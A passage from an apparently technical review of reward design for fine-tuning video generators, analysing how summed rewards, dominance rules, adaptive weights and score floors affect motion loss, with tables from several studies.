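With VideoReward's three scores, almost all movement disappeared, and only two of 72 videos (2.78%) counted as moving. The reward included a motion score throughout, but it did not prevent this loss. Replacing VQ with HPSv3 raised VBench's overall score by more than nine points, but only two more videos counted as moving. A developer who watched only the overall score would have taken this for a clear success despite the lack of movement.

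The third row is also hard to reconcile with LongCat-Video's account, in which a motion-quality reward was enough to offset HPSv3's bias towards still video. The results may differ because LongCat-Video's motion judge had extra training and was given only greyscale video, because its developers normalised each reward before adding, or because the two teams fine-tuned very different generators. Whatever the reason, adding VideoReward's MQ to HPSv3 doesn't reliably preserve movement.

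The weight of 0.7 penalizes stillness without ruling it out. A completely still video loses 0.7 points compared with one at the threshold, but it could recover them with 0.7 points of MQ, about 0.5 points of TA, or 3.5 points on both HPSv3 rewards. HPSv3 rose by far more than that during training, yet movement also increased, so the generator evidently didn't have to give up movement to make better-looking videos.

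### Limits of the movement reward

The gain in dynamic degree was partly to be expected, because VBench also calculates this score from RAFT's estimates. The researchers therefore trained the generator on nearly the same measurement that they used to judge it. The score measures only how much the videos move, so a higher score doesn't mean that the movement looks natural or suits the prompt.

The choice of baseline also makes the improvement look larger. The first row of the table is the generator without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt during sampling. With guidance, the original generator had a dynamic degree of 65.28 and an overall score of 83.10, only about one point below the fine-tuned version. It also had a higher VBench semantic score, which measures how well videos follow prompts (80.64 against 76.28), although TA had the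 largest weight in the training reward. However, the fine-tuned generator works without guidance, so sampling takes less compute.

For SkyReels-I2V, a generator that animates a starting image, the researchers changed the movement reward. They subtracted the median movement of all pixels from that of the fastest 5%. A steady sideways camera movement shifts most pixels by a similar amount, so subtracting the median largely removes the camera's movement and leaves the subject's. The new reward rises from 0 at 3 pixels per frame to 1 at 5 pixels, then falls back to 0 at 8 pixels to avoid rewarding frantic movement.

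They used the resulting mixture with their own method and with two related ones, DiffusionNFT and RAM:

| SkyReels-I2V | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 64.63 | 81.68 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 86.16 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 86.61 |
| Velocity matching | 72.36 | 86.27 |

The three methods have almost the same overall scores, but two of them reduced movement even though movement directly increased the reward. The methods also differ in how they restrain the generator. RAM pulls it towards the original version, DiffusionNFT pulls it towards an average of its own recent versions, and velocity matching ran without any such pull. This doesn't explain the reduced movement, since a pull towards the original should have preserved the original's movement.

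In a further run on SkyReels at its full resolution, the researchers normalised each reward before adding them together, as LongCat-Video's developers did, and halved the weight of MQ. Dynamic degree was 49.19, compared with 54.10 for the original without guidance and 38.62 with it. Because the resolution, the MQ weight and the order of normalisation all changed at once, it is unclear from this run which order preserves movement better.

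## Rules that stop one dimension from paying for another

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one dimension make up for any loss on another, whatever the weights. To prevent this, a developer can avoid training on videos that gain on one dimension by losing on another, adjust the weights during training, or set a minimum for each score.

### Multi-dimensional preference optimization

Xu and colleagues built such a refusal into DPO. Their method, multi-dimensional preference optimization (MPO), changes only the choice of training pairs:

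1. The generator makes several videos for each prompt (four in the main experiment).
2. VisionReward scores every video on all nine dimensions.
3. A program checks each pair of videos for dominance. One video dominates the other if it scores at least as high on every dimension.
4. The program keeps a pair only if one video dominates, and labels that video as the better one.
5. Ordinary DPO trains the generator on the remaining pairs.

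Video A from the earlier example scores 2, 2 and −2, and video B scores 0.5 on all three dimensions. A ranks higher with equal weights. Under MPO neither video dominates, because A leads on visual and motion quality and B leads on text alignment. The program therefore discards the pair, and the generator doesn't learn to imitate A or to avoid it.

The dimensions' weights don't affect this test. VisionReward's Dynamic score has very little weight in the total, but under MPO a lower Dynamic score disqualifies a video just as a lower Alignment score does.

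### Results on CogVideoX-5B

Xu and colleagues compared MPO with plain DPO, which labels pairs by VisionReward's total score, on the generator CogVideoX-5B. Each run used about 5,000 pairs and 300 training steps. The table gives average VisionReward scores on MonetBench prompts:

| Score | Original | DPO | DPO with MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
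| Dynamic | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Plain DPO made objects keep their shapes better (Preservation) but lowered Alignment and cut motion (Dynamic) by 36%. With the MPO rule, Alignment rose above its original level, but Dynamic still fell by 21%.

The evidence on alignment is weaker than the evidence on motion. A single answer can change a video's Alignment score by 1.142 points, so averages vary considerably between sets of videos. By a rough estimate, if two identical generators each made one video for 1,000 prompts, their average scores would typically differ by about 0.03. Plain DPO's drop of 0.036 could therefore be chance, although MPO's lead of 0.069 over plain DPO is harder to attribute to chance. Dynamic scores vary far less, so their fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

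VisionReward both selected the training pairs and scored the results, which makes the evaluation circular. The published results also omit the scores for four dimensions. Subtracting the listed scores from the totals shows that these four account for more than half of the overall gain in both runs. One of them is Stability, which can rise when a video has less motion. Without the separate scores, readers cannot tell whether any of the four fell.

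The two runs differed in more than the dominance rule. To get 5,000 pairs for each, Xu and colleagues set a "threshold of the total score" of 0.8 for DPO and 0.6 for MPO. Since the average video scores above 4, the threshold is presumably the minimum gap between the total scores of the two videos in a pair. Plain DPO therefore learned from pairs with larger gaps, which alone might have pushed the generator further towards motionless, well-preserved shapes. The runs were also more alike than their names suggest, because 3,814 of the 5,270 pairs in the DPO run already satisfied the dominance rule and only 28% contained a trade-off.

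A larger experiment used the smaller generator CogVideoX-2B and about 9,400 MPO pairs. Preservation rose from 0.584 to 0.661 and Stability from 0.272 to 0.309, while Dynamic fell from 0.047 to 0.036. DPO with labels from VideoScore, the older judge, left Dynamic almost unchanged at 0.046 but lowered Preservation and Stability. Xu and colleagues also had five annotators compare videos, and the annotators preferred those generated after training with VisionReward. That comparison tests the judge and the rule together, so it can't show what MPO alone contributed. The four VBench measures in the experiment don't include dynamic degree.

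### Why motion still fell

Xu and colleagues don't explain the remaining loss of motion. The explanations here are inferences from their definitions and results.

A video passes the test if it scores at least as high as its rival on each dimension. Ties on the Dynamic score must be common because it has only four possible values. It counts only camera motion, so videos of a running dog and a frozen dog both score zero if the camera is still. The video of the frozen dog can then gain up to 0.717 points for an intact shape and a stable picture, which is enough to clear the minimum lead of 0.6. If the prompt doesn't name an action, the rule doesn't prevent the program from labelling that video as the better one.

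That explains how object motion could disappear, but not why the Dynamic score fell. In every pair that MPO kept, the better video had at least as much camera motion as the worse one, as measured by VisionReward. Yet the generator learned to move the camera less. Filtering training pairs limits the examples but doesn't determine what the network learns from them. Here the examples rewarded intact shapes, and the easiest way to keep shapes intact may be to move everything less, including the camera.

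The filter probably also raises the share of still-camera videos. A pair in which both cameras are still can't fail on Dynamic, but a pair with different camera motion often can.

A finer test would not necessarily do better. Xu and colleagues also tried dominance on each of the 20 sub-dimensions and on each of the 64 questions, lowering the minimum lead to 0.5 and 0.4 to keep the number of pairs at 5,000:

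| Rule | Minimum lead | Total score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No dominance rule | 0.8 | 4.515 |
| Dominance by dimension | 0.6 | 4.573 |
| Dominance by sub-dimension | 0.5 | 4.539 |
| Dominance by question | 0.4 | 4.514 |

Dominance by question did no better than plain DPO on total score. The stricter rule left fewer pairs to choose from, and accepting smaller leads probably made the labels less reliable. But total score is the wrong measure here because the object-motion questions have zero weight in it. If the program compared the raw answers, dominance by question would still have counted those questions and prevented a video of a frozen dog from beating one of a running dog. The experiment therefore can't show which version protects motion best.

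### The cost of discarding pairs

If the dimensions varied independently and never tied, one of two videos would dominate the other with probability 2/2ᴷ, where K is the number of dimensions, so each added dimension would halve the probability. It would be 25% for VideoReward's three dimensions and 0.8% for VisionReward's eight, not counting Safety, which is always zero.

In practice a larger share of pairs qualifies, because scores rise and fall together and often tie. Four videos for each of 22,000 prompts give 132,000 possible pairs, and the CogVideoX-2B experiment kept about 7% of them. It therefore needed about nine videos for each pair it used, and generating video is expensive. In a parallel experiment on still images, with five dimensions, Xu and colleagues kept 760,000 of about 1.77 million possible pairs, or 43%.

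The discarded pairs are also the ones in which the dimensions conflict. If a generator tends to make either sharp, still videos or blurry, lively ones, the program discards almost every comparison between the two types. The generator then gets little guidance on which type to prefer, which is the choice that matters most.

At the other extreme, the rule has no effect when the scores repeat one another. If all three of VideoReward's scores reflected the same impression of quality, one video would dominate the other in nearly every pair, and MPO would choose the same pairs as selection by total score.

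Dominance gives even less protection when a method uses it to reward videos individually. *POCA* (2026), a method for images that contain writing, applies it within GRPO. It reinforces the samples in a group that no other sample dominates, penalises a set of clearly poor ones and gives the rest an advantage of zero. The sole top scorer on any dimension is always non-dominated, however badly it does on the others, so Video A would qualify because nothing in its group beats it on visual quality. MPO avoids this by checking whether a video beats a particular rival on every dimension.

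### TaRoS: new weights for every group

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, introduces TaRoS, which keeps the weighted sum but recalculates its weights for each group of videos. The weights depend on how high the scores are and how well they separate the videos. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* measures separation with the Hoyer index, where G is the number of videos in the group and r is the list of their scores on one dimension:

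S(r) = (√G − ‖r‖₁ / ‖r‖₂) / (√G − 1)

Here ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 when only one video has a score other than zero. Each dimension j then gets a utility g and a weight w:

g_j = h(mean of r_j − τ_j) + β · (S(r_j) − S(r_{j+1}))

w_j = exp(g_j) / sum of exp(g) over all dimensions

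The function h is a smooth step such as the sigmoid, τ_j is a threshold, and β sets the influence of separation. The dimensions have a fixed order that starts with visual quality, and each one's separation counts relative to the next one's. The last dimension has no successor, so its separation counts in full. TaRoS uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the scores, then applies the usual GRPO normalisation to the sums.

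Because h increases with the mean, a dimension on which the group does well gets more weight, and one on which it does badly gets less. The threshold τ therefore works in the opposite way to a minimum requirement. Suppose a group consists of videos A and B, all thresholds are zero, h is the plain sigmoid and the separation term is left out. The means are 1.25 for VQ and MQ and −0.75 for TA, which gives weights of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. A then leads B by 0.54 points, compared with 0.17 under equal weights, so TaRoS would more strongly favour A, the video that does not match its prompt.

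This follows from the method's purpose. The paper argues that training on meaning is mostly noise until the pictures are good enough, so a dimension should gain influence as it becomes reliable. That order may make sense for learning, but it doesn't protect the weakest dimension.

TaRoS is also meant to reduce the weight of saturated scores, meaning scores that have become nearly equal across a group, but its formula does this only weakly. The published thresholds, between 0.68 and 0.75, suggest that scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores on one dimension go from a mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a uniform 0.95. With 16 videos, a plain sigmoid and β = 0.3, the higher mean adds about 0.05 to the utility and the lost separation subtracts less than 0.01, so the saturated dimension gains weight. A different choice of h could change the numbers, but a high mean always offsets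 some of the effect of low separation.

The Hoyer index is also an odd measure of how well scores separate videos, because it favours dimensions where one video scores far above the others over those where one scores far below. For four videos scoring 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 it is 0.69, and for 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.21, although the spread is the same.

### TaRoS against fixed weights

The paper tests TaRoS against DanceGRPO with fixed weights on the small generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. With VideoReward as the judge, the VBench scores were:

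| | Original | Fixed weights | TaRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relationship | 68.08 | 62.89 | 67.16 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.92 | 58.99 | 60.88 |
| Imaging quality | 67.65 | 66.61 | 67.92 |
| Multiple objects | 59.14 | 57.54 | 59.73 |
| Object class | 74.84 | 77.68 | 76.42 |
| Scene | 22.38 | 25.79 | 24.62 |
| VBench total | 79.58 | 79.46 | 79.84 |

Training with fixed weights lowered the generator's score on spatial relationships, which measures whether objects appear where the prompt places them, by more than five points. TaRoS reduced the loss to less than one point, but it also produced smaller gains on object class and scene. TaRoS changed the generator's scores less than fixed weights did on eight of the nine individual measures in the paper's comparison, so part of its advantage may come from changing the generator less overall.

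But VideoReward's scores don't suggest that TaRoS trained the generator less. In a separate test, fixed weights raised TA from −1.914 to −1.172 but lowered VQ from 3.448 to 3.412. TaRoS raised TA further, to −0.711, and also raised VQ to 3.501 and MQ slightly.

Other settings gave less balanced results. When the researchers raised β to 0.5, VQ and TA were at their best, but MQ ended at 0.28, slightly below its original 0.291. The paper presents this as robustness to the choice of β, but it is a small example of trading one dimension for two others. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, TaRoS with the general-purpose VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge raised VBench's total from 81.46 to 82.09 but lowered aesthetic quality from 65.33 to 60.68. The paper says that TaRoS reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

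Changing the judge helped almost as much as changing the weights. On the small generator, fixed weights with Qwen2.5-VL-72B in place of VideoReward gave a spatial score of 66.34, recovering 3.45 of the 5.19 lost points. TaRoS with VideoReward recovered 4.27. Combining TaRoS with Qwen2.5-VL-72B raised the score to 72.00, above the original.

In a survey, 65 people compared videos from TaRoS with videos from the original generator. They preferred TaRoS in 51.8% of judgments on visual quality and 47.6% on motion, and the original in 16.9% and 18.9%. The survey didn't include the generator trained with fixed weights, so it is evidence that fine-tuning helps, but not that changing the weights does. The paper's VBench tables don't report dynamic degree.

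### Putting a floor under each score

A floor states the requirement directly: the generator's average score on a dimension must not fall below a chosen value. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, applied floors to an image generator. They looked for the generator that stays closest to the original while meeting every floor bᵢ:

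minimise KL(p_new ‖ p_orig), subject to average rᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every reward i

The solution is

p_new ∝ p_orig · exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₘrₘ)

This is a weighted sum again. The weights λᵢ, known as Lagrange multipliers, are not fixed in advance, though. Training adjusts them according to the results:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η · (bᵢ − average rᵢ))

Here η is a step size. A multiplier grows as long as its score is below the floor and shrinks once the score is above it. (The paper prints this update with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own derivation and would reward whatever is already good enough.)

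A developer can also maximise the sum of VideoReward's three scores with a floor of 0 for TA, which makes the TA weight 1 + λ. Videos A and B have an average TA of −0.75, so with η = 0.5 a single update raises λ from 0 to 0.375. The TA weight is now 1.375, above the 1.2 at which B overtakes A. If the generator then raised VQ and MQ further while lowering TA, λ would rise again. In TaRoS, by contrast, the same low average reduces TA's weight.

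With floors, developers also don't have to guess weights, which predicted the results poorly in Liu and colleagues' guidance experiment. The developer sets the minimum score for a dimension, and the training procedure determines its weight.

Khalafi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with MPS, a reward model for image preference, plus two terms that discouraged excessive saturation and contrast. With equal weights, the generator satisfied the two extra terms, but its MPS score fell. When training instead required a 50% improvement on each, the generator came close to meeting every requirement. In another experiment with several image reward models, equal weights led the generator to overfit one and neglect harder ones such as HPS. Setting a minimum for each score brought them all up to the required level and kept the generator closer to the original. As with MPO, the evaluation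 used the same scores as the training.

A floor on an average still allows individual failures. If half the videos score −2 on text alignment and half score 2, the average is 0 and the generator meets a floor of 0. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead marks each sample 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and limits how often violations may occur. A video developer could require, for example, that no more than 5% of videos score below −1 on text alignment.

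Girgis and colleagues also show that multipliers work badly with GRPO if the program adds the scores before normalising them, because raising one multiplier then changes the hidden weights of all the other scores. They therefore normalise each score first. In tests on a small grid world, simulated driving and mathematics problems, this made training more stable and met the limits more reliably.

Even a correctly normalised floor works only if the videos in a group differ. If all eight videos for a prompt are frozen, they all receive the same penalty, so every advantage from the floor is zero, whatever the multiplier. A floor should therefore take effect early, while some videos still move.

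Floors may also be impossible to meet together. The theory assumes that some generator satisfies all of them by some margin. If none does, the multipliers keep growing and the floors increasingly outweigh everything else. A floor constrains only the score, so a generator could meet a floor on VisionReward's Dynamic score by sweeping the camera past motionless subjects.

### Minimum scores, gates and ceilings

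A simpler rule uses the lowest of a video's scores as its reward:

R = min(VQ, MQ, TA)

Video A then gets −2 and video B gets 0.5, so B wins without any multiplier. If alignment is already the lowest score, no gain in visual quality can make up for a further loss of alignment. However, the rule ignores every dimension except the weakest, so a video scoring 3, 3 and 0.5 would tie with B. The rule also depends on the dimensions sharing a common scale. In VideoReward's raw scores, the original HunyuanVideo 1.5 averaged about two points higher on TA than on VQ or MQ, so the minimum would nearly always come from VQ or MQ, and alignment could fall a long way before it affected the minimum.

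A gate makes some rewards conditional on others. Girgis and colleagues describe GDPO, a method for language models, which can count certain rewards only after a prerequisite score passes a threshold. If VQ and MQ counted only for videos with a TA of at least 0, A would again get −2.

Developers can also cap each score, which limits how much a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz used multipliers to stop each of a language model's rewards from rising past the point where it is a useful guide. With VQ and MQ capped at 1, A's total drops from 2 to 0 and B's stays at 1.5. Caps are well suited to preventing reward hacking because they remove the incentive to push a score into the range where the judge is least reliable. But the developer has to find that range, and Moskovitz found that it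 shifts when the rewards are correlated.

### The gap in video fine-tuning

Floors of this kind are an established method for language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for instance, sets a minimum performance requirement for each constrained objective. As of early December 2026, no published fine-tuning method for video appears to set a floor for each quality dimension or to use the lowest dimension score as its reward.

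The closest constrained objective for video is in *SHIFT* (2026), a method for improving motion in video generators. It maximises a single reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the original generator. The constraint's multiplier is β, the usual weight of the KL penalty. The cap limits how much the generator changes overall, but all of the permitted change could be a decline in one dimension.

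*HiPhy* (Kazimi, Borse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a minimum-score rule. It trains a model to write prompts for an unchanged video generator so that the videos show physical events in full. For an apple falling into water, the expected stages are the fall, the splash and the sinking, and the splash has stages of its own. A VLM lists the stages it finds in the video. A detailed stage counts only if it and every broader stage above it match the expected ones closely enough, so a video without a splash gets no credit for the shape of the splash.

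The score for the order of events is a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts before taking a root. A zero on one part therefore makes the whole ordering score zero, however high the others are. But Kazimi and colleagues then average the ordering score with scores for completeness and closeness of match, so a complete failure of ordering removes at most a third of the reward available for that event. They normalise the rewards for the separate events and for the whole video and add them up, so a better-looking video can again make up for a missing splash.

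## Why motion is the dimension most often sacrificed

Floors and dominance rules can protect motion only if at least one score falls when a video loses motion. Often the scores rise instead, because a video with less motion also shows fewer faults.

### Why still footage wins comparisons

Video generators handle slow scenes much better than fast ones. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) reports that when annotators create preference data by comparing two videos for the same prompt, one video is often clean but nearly static, while the other has the requested movement along with distorted limbs or flicker. The annotators tend to pick the clean one.

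Annotators can favor still videos without disliking movement. Suppose that 60% of a generator's lively videos contain a visible artifact, compared with 20% of its still ones. An annotator looks only for artifacts and chooses at random when both videos are clean or both are flawed. This annotator will pick a still video over a lively one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score still videos higher, and a generator can then raise its score by producing less motion. The link between motion and artifacts may also explain why VisionReward's regression gave object motion no weight.

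Measures of consistency between frames, by definition, give higher scores to videos with less motion. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* reports that one such measure averaged 0.869 on edited videos and rose to 1.000 when every frame was replaced with a copy of the first.

*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation between motion and static visual quality in the scores of its own reward model, which was trained on about 121,000 human-labeled videos. The text gives no coefficient. The correlation could come from the videos themselves, the annotators' habits or the model's errors.

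### Comparing videos that move alike

Wu and colleagues generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts, and human annotators picked a clear winner in about 10,000 of the pairs. Training on these pairs with ordinary Flow-DPO improved picture quality but reduced movement. This training used no reward model, so flaws in reward models can't be the only cause of the bias against movement.

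Their remedy makes both videos in a pair move alike. They blend a real video x with noise and let the generator finish it twice, with different noise each time:

starting point = (1 − η) · x + η · noise

The generator starts partway through denoising from a noised real video, with η between 0.65 and 0.8. Because the noisiest denoising steps determine the large movements, its outputs keep most of the real video's movement while the details vary. The annotators then compare two videos with roughly the same movement, so they can't prefer one just because it is static.

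The table shows VBench scores for 419 prompts about people in motion:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 56.26 | 93.56 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 61.20 | 97.43 |
| DPO with motion-matched pairs | 79.95 | 59.84 | 97.11 |
| DenseDPO: matched pairs, labels for each second | 84.73 | 61.52 | 97.33 |

Matching the movement recovered about two thirds of the loss but sacrificed some picture quality, because the generator learns less from similar videos. DenseDPO makes up for this by having annotators compare the two videos second by second. In more than 60% of pairs, annotators preferred each video for at least one second, which a single label for the whole clip would have hidden. The full method kept the original amount of movement and needed only a third as many labelled videos as ordinary DPO. On another set of 128 prompts, ordinary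 DPO reduced movement less, lowering dynamic degree from 84.16 to 80.25, so the size of the effect depends on the prompts.

Matched pairs are also hard for reward models. VideoReward agreed with the annotators on 59.65% of the five-second pairs and VisionReward on 62.11%, both well below their results on VideoGen-RewardBench. A judge can't rank these videos by differences in movement. But the videos also come from a single generator and look alike in other ways, so the lack of differences in movement may explain only part of the drop.

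### Changing how much each video counts

Yang and colleagues keep ordinary pairs but change the weight of each video within them, a method they call McDPO. Their reward model scores the motion of objects and of the camera. Let d be the preferred video's total motion score minus the rejected video's:

weight of preferred video = 0.5 + σ(d)

weight of rejected video = 2 − weight of preferred video

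If the two videos move equally, both weights are 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. If the preferred video scores two points lower on motion, its weight falls to 0.62 and the rejected video's rises to 1.38. The generator is then trained less strongly to imitate the stiller video. But it is also trained more strongly to avoid the rejected video, which has more motion, and this works against the purpose of the method.

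On the generator VideoCrafter2, movement nevertheless stayed at its original level. VideoDPO, the comparison method, labels its pairs with a combination of automatic quality measures:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 97.73 | 80.44 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 81.93 |
| McDPO, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 82.81 |
| McDPO, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 83.15 |
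| McDPO, both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO raised the VBench total while dynamic degree fell by almost ten points. It also made motion less smooth. Reduced movement alone would not do that, so training must have damaged the motion in other ways too. Yang and colleagues changed both the weights and the judge that labels the pairs, so either or both could explain McDPO's advantage over VideoDPO. The table has no run with their labels and equal weights. But correcting for both kinds of motion preserved more movement than correcting for either alone, which suggests that the weights contributed.

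### Removing motion and nothing else

Neither method tests whether a score named after motion responds to it. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* does, using videos from generators that edit existing footage. Such a generator receives a source video and an instruction, for example to change a person's clothes. From each edited video, the researchers made three versions of the same length:

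- Hold-2 keeps every second frame and shows it twice.
- Hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times.
- The frozen version repeats the first frame throughout.

They did this for 120 edits from the VE-Bench benchmark, made by eight editing models. Each judge scored the original and its three altered versions, and the researchers counted how often an altered version scored highest. Because three of the four versions were altered, a judge choosing at random would pick an altered one 75% of the time.

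VideoReward's overall score did so in 76% of cases, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Its motion-quality score did so in 98% of cases and its text-alignment score in 22%. In direct comparisons, the motion score ranked the frozen clip above the moving original 93% of the time.

This test shows what a score measures more clearly than agreement with annotators on pairs from different generators, where a model can often match the annotators just by recognising the stronger generator. Here, every altered version consists entirely of frames from the original, so the subject, picture style and generator are the same. Because the guidelines count still scenes as a fault, a motion quality score should fall as movement disappears, but VideoReward's rose.

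The motion score apparently responds more to uneven movement than to missing movement, so it would not penalize a generator that slows everything down evenly. When the researchers slowed each clip to a fifth of its speed, blending neighbouring frames to keep it smooth, the original had the higher motion score in only 11% of cases. When they instead inserted four short freezes at random points, the original scored higher in 69% of cases, close to the 71.6% on the stutter test in *IsoVRBench*.

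Other judges also had trouble with mild motion suppression. The overall score from VideoScore, VideoScore2's predecessor, ranked an altered version first in 80% of cases. On a separate set of edits, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 gave the originals an average of 5.29 out of 7 and frozen clips 3.71, but it gave hold-2 versions 5.38.

In a survey, 25 people cast 500 votes on pairs of clips made from 30 source videos. They preferred the original to the hold-2 version in 96% of votes and to the hold-4 version in 98%. VideoReward's motion score agreed with the majority on only 20% of the hold-2 pairs and 10% of the hold-4 pairs. The raters judged which video better carried out the instruction, not which had better motion, but the clips in each pair differed only in motion.

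The result also limits what a rise in the motion score can prove. *Salt* (2026), a method for making video generators faster, raised VideoReward's motion score on three generators. On one of them, Causal Forcing, dynamic degree in 30-second videos fell from 76.95 to 54.02 while smoothness and flicker improved. The movement may have become calmer and more coherent, or much of it may have disappeared. VideoReward's motion score can rise in either case, so the increase doesn't show which happened.

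### One score against another

The average scores show why VideoReward's overall verdict came out near chance. The visual-quality row is calculated here, on the assumption that the overall score is the sum of the three:

| Score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 |
| Visual quality | −0.72 | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.62 |
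| Overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 |

Freezing a clip raises its motion score by 0.52 and its visual quality score by 0.10 but lowers its text alignment score by 0.59, so the total rises by 0.03. Text alignment probably falls because a frozen clip no longer shows the action described in the text, and this loss offsets the mistaken rise in the motion score. For hold-2, the motion and alignment changes cancel exactly, so the small gain in visual quality gives the altered version the higher total.

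Separate scores therefore helped here, but the useful one was text alignment rather than motion quality. If a developer saw movement fading and doubled the weight on motion quality, the frozen clip's average lead over the original would grow from 0.03 to 0.55 points. Doubling the weight on text alignment would instead put the original ahead by 0.56, though this protection works only when the text names an action.

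### Limits of the test

The clips are edits, whereas VideoReward was trained on videos generated from text alone. Several of the editing models date from 2023, and their output may flicker. Holding frames removes some of that flicker, so the higher motion scores for held frames could be partly justified by the steadier footage. But flicker can't be the whole explanation, because the motion score also failed to match people's judgments on the survey clips, two thirds of which came from a newer in-house editor.

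At VideoReward's default of two frames per second, hold-2 shifts each sampled frame by at most one position, so the judge should receive almost the same images. But its scores changed a lot, which suggests that the mild versions' results depend on how the researchers sampled the clips. The frozen version doesn't have this problem because it looks still at any sampling rate.

Even when a judge prefers still clips, a generator trained on its scores may not learn to make them. The researchers fine-tuned two generators against a combined reward for following the instruction, preserving the source and keeping frames consistent. On VE-Bench, this reward ranked an altered version first in 97% of cases. Training on it cut movement by 61% in UniVideo, counting only videos that had real movement to begin with, but raised it by 19% in CogVideoX-2b. Picking the best of several ordinary outputs caused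 no comparable loss in UniVideo, presumably because none of the candidates was as still as the altered clips. The researchers did not fine-tune any generator against VideoReward's scores.

### What happens when a generator trains on VideoReward

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, did run that experiment, for text-to-video. They used GRPO to fine-tune Wan2.1-T2V-14B, the larger version of Wan2.1, with three different judges. Each group had six videos, and training included a small KL penalty. The VBench results were:

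| Judge used in training | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 98.5 |
| VideoReward | 41.6 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 98.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3 | 65.2 | 63.9 | 98.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 99.0 |

With VideoReward, picture quality improved slightly, but dynamic degree fell by 17 points. The direction matches both the frame-holding test and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, where training on VideoReward's three scores nearly eliminated movement in the small version of the same generator.

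UnifiedReward-Flex, the judge that Wang and colleagues introduce, is a VLM that compares two videos and explains its choice in writing. It always considers the match with the prompt, visual quality and camera work. It can add a dimension when the prompt calls for one, such as "Action Dynamics & Physics" for a fight scene. In training, it compares every pair of videos in a group, and a video's reward depends on how often it wins:

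advantage = 0.7 × advantage on the fixed dimensions + 0.3 × advantage on the overall verdict

The first term uses a video's average win rate across the three fixed dimensions. An added motion dimension enters only through the overall verdict, so it can affect only the smaller term. Wang and colleagues also trained without the overall verdict, and VBench's total score barely changed (82.89 against 83.08). They don't report dynamic degree for that run, so it isn't clear how much the added dimensions contributed to the gain in movement.

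UnifiedReward-Think, an earlier judge that uses a fixed list of criteria, kept movement almost unchanged, so a judge can evidently avoid VideoReward's effect without creating new dimensions for each prompt. But the comparison also changes several other things, including the judge's size and whether it reasons in writing. Wang and colleagues also don't state how they weighted VideoReward's three scores, which matters because its motion and text-alignment scores can conflict.

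The short training clips may have put VideoReward at a disadvantage too. They had 33 frames, or about two seconds at Wan2.1's usual frame rate, so at its default setting VideoReward would have processed about four frames of each. UnifiedReward-Flex's gain was also much smaller on the newer Wan2.2, where dynamic degree rose from 80.0 to 80.5.

*Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used VideoReward's motion score and reports livelier videos. It trained a fast generator to imitate a slower one, a process called distillation, and multiplied each video's training signal by exp(2 × MQ), where MQ is the motion quality score. A video with a one-point lead in MQ therefore counted about 7.4 times as much. But the study also changed the generator's memory of earlier frames to stop it from copying the opening of the video, so the livelier motion could come from either change. Training the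 generator to imitate the slower one may also have limited how far it could exploit the score.

### Giving the judge motion to look at

The study that introduced the frame-holding test also produced a judge that passes it. The starting point was the study's own reward model for video edits, based on a VLM with 32 billion parameters. A linear classifier on the model's internal features could tell originals from frozen clips 96.2% of the time, but its accuracy for hold-2 and hold-4 was 52.9%, about the same as guessing. Further training on examples didn't help with mild suppression either, and the model preferred the original to hold-2 in only 47% of cases.

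They therefore gave the network the change between frames as an additional input:

Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t)

Here x_t is frame t, and tanh squeezes each difference into the range from −1 to 1. A repeated frame gives a difference of exactly zero. Every other difference is zero in a hold-2 clip, as are three out of four in a hold-4 clip and all of them in a frozen clip. LongCat-Video had instead given its motion judge video without colour, which removes a distraction but adds no information about movement.

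Training then used three signals:

- The model learned to score an original edit above its held and frozen versions.
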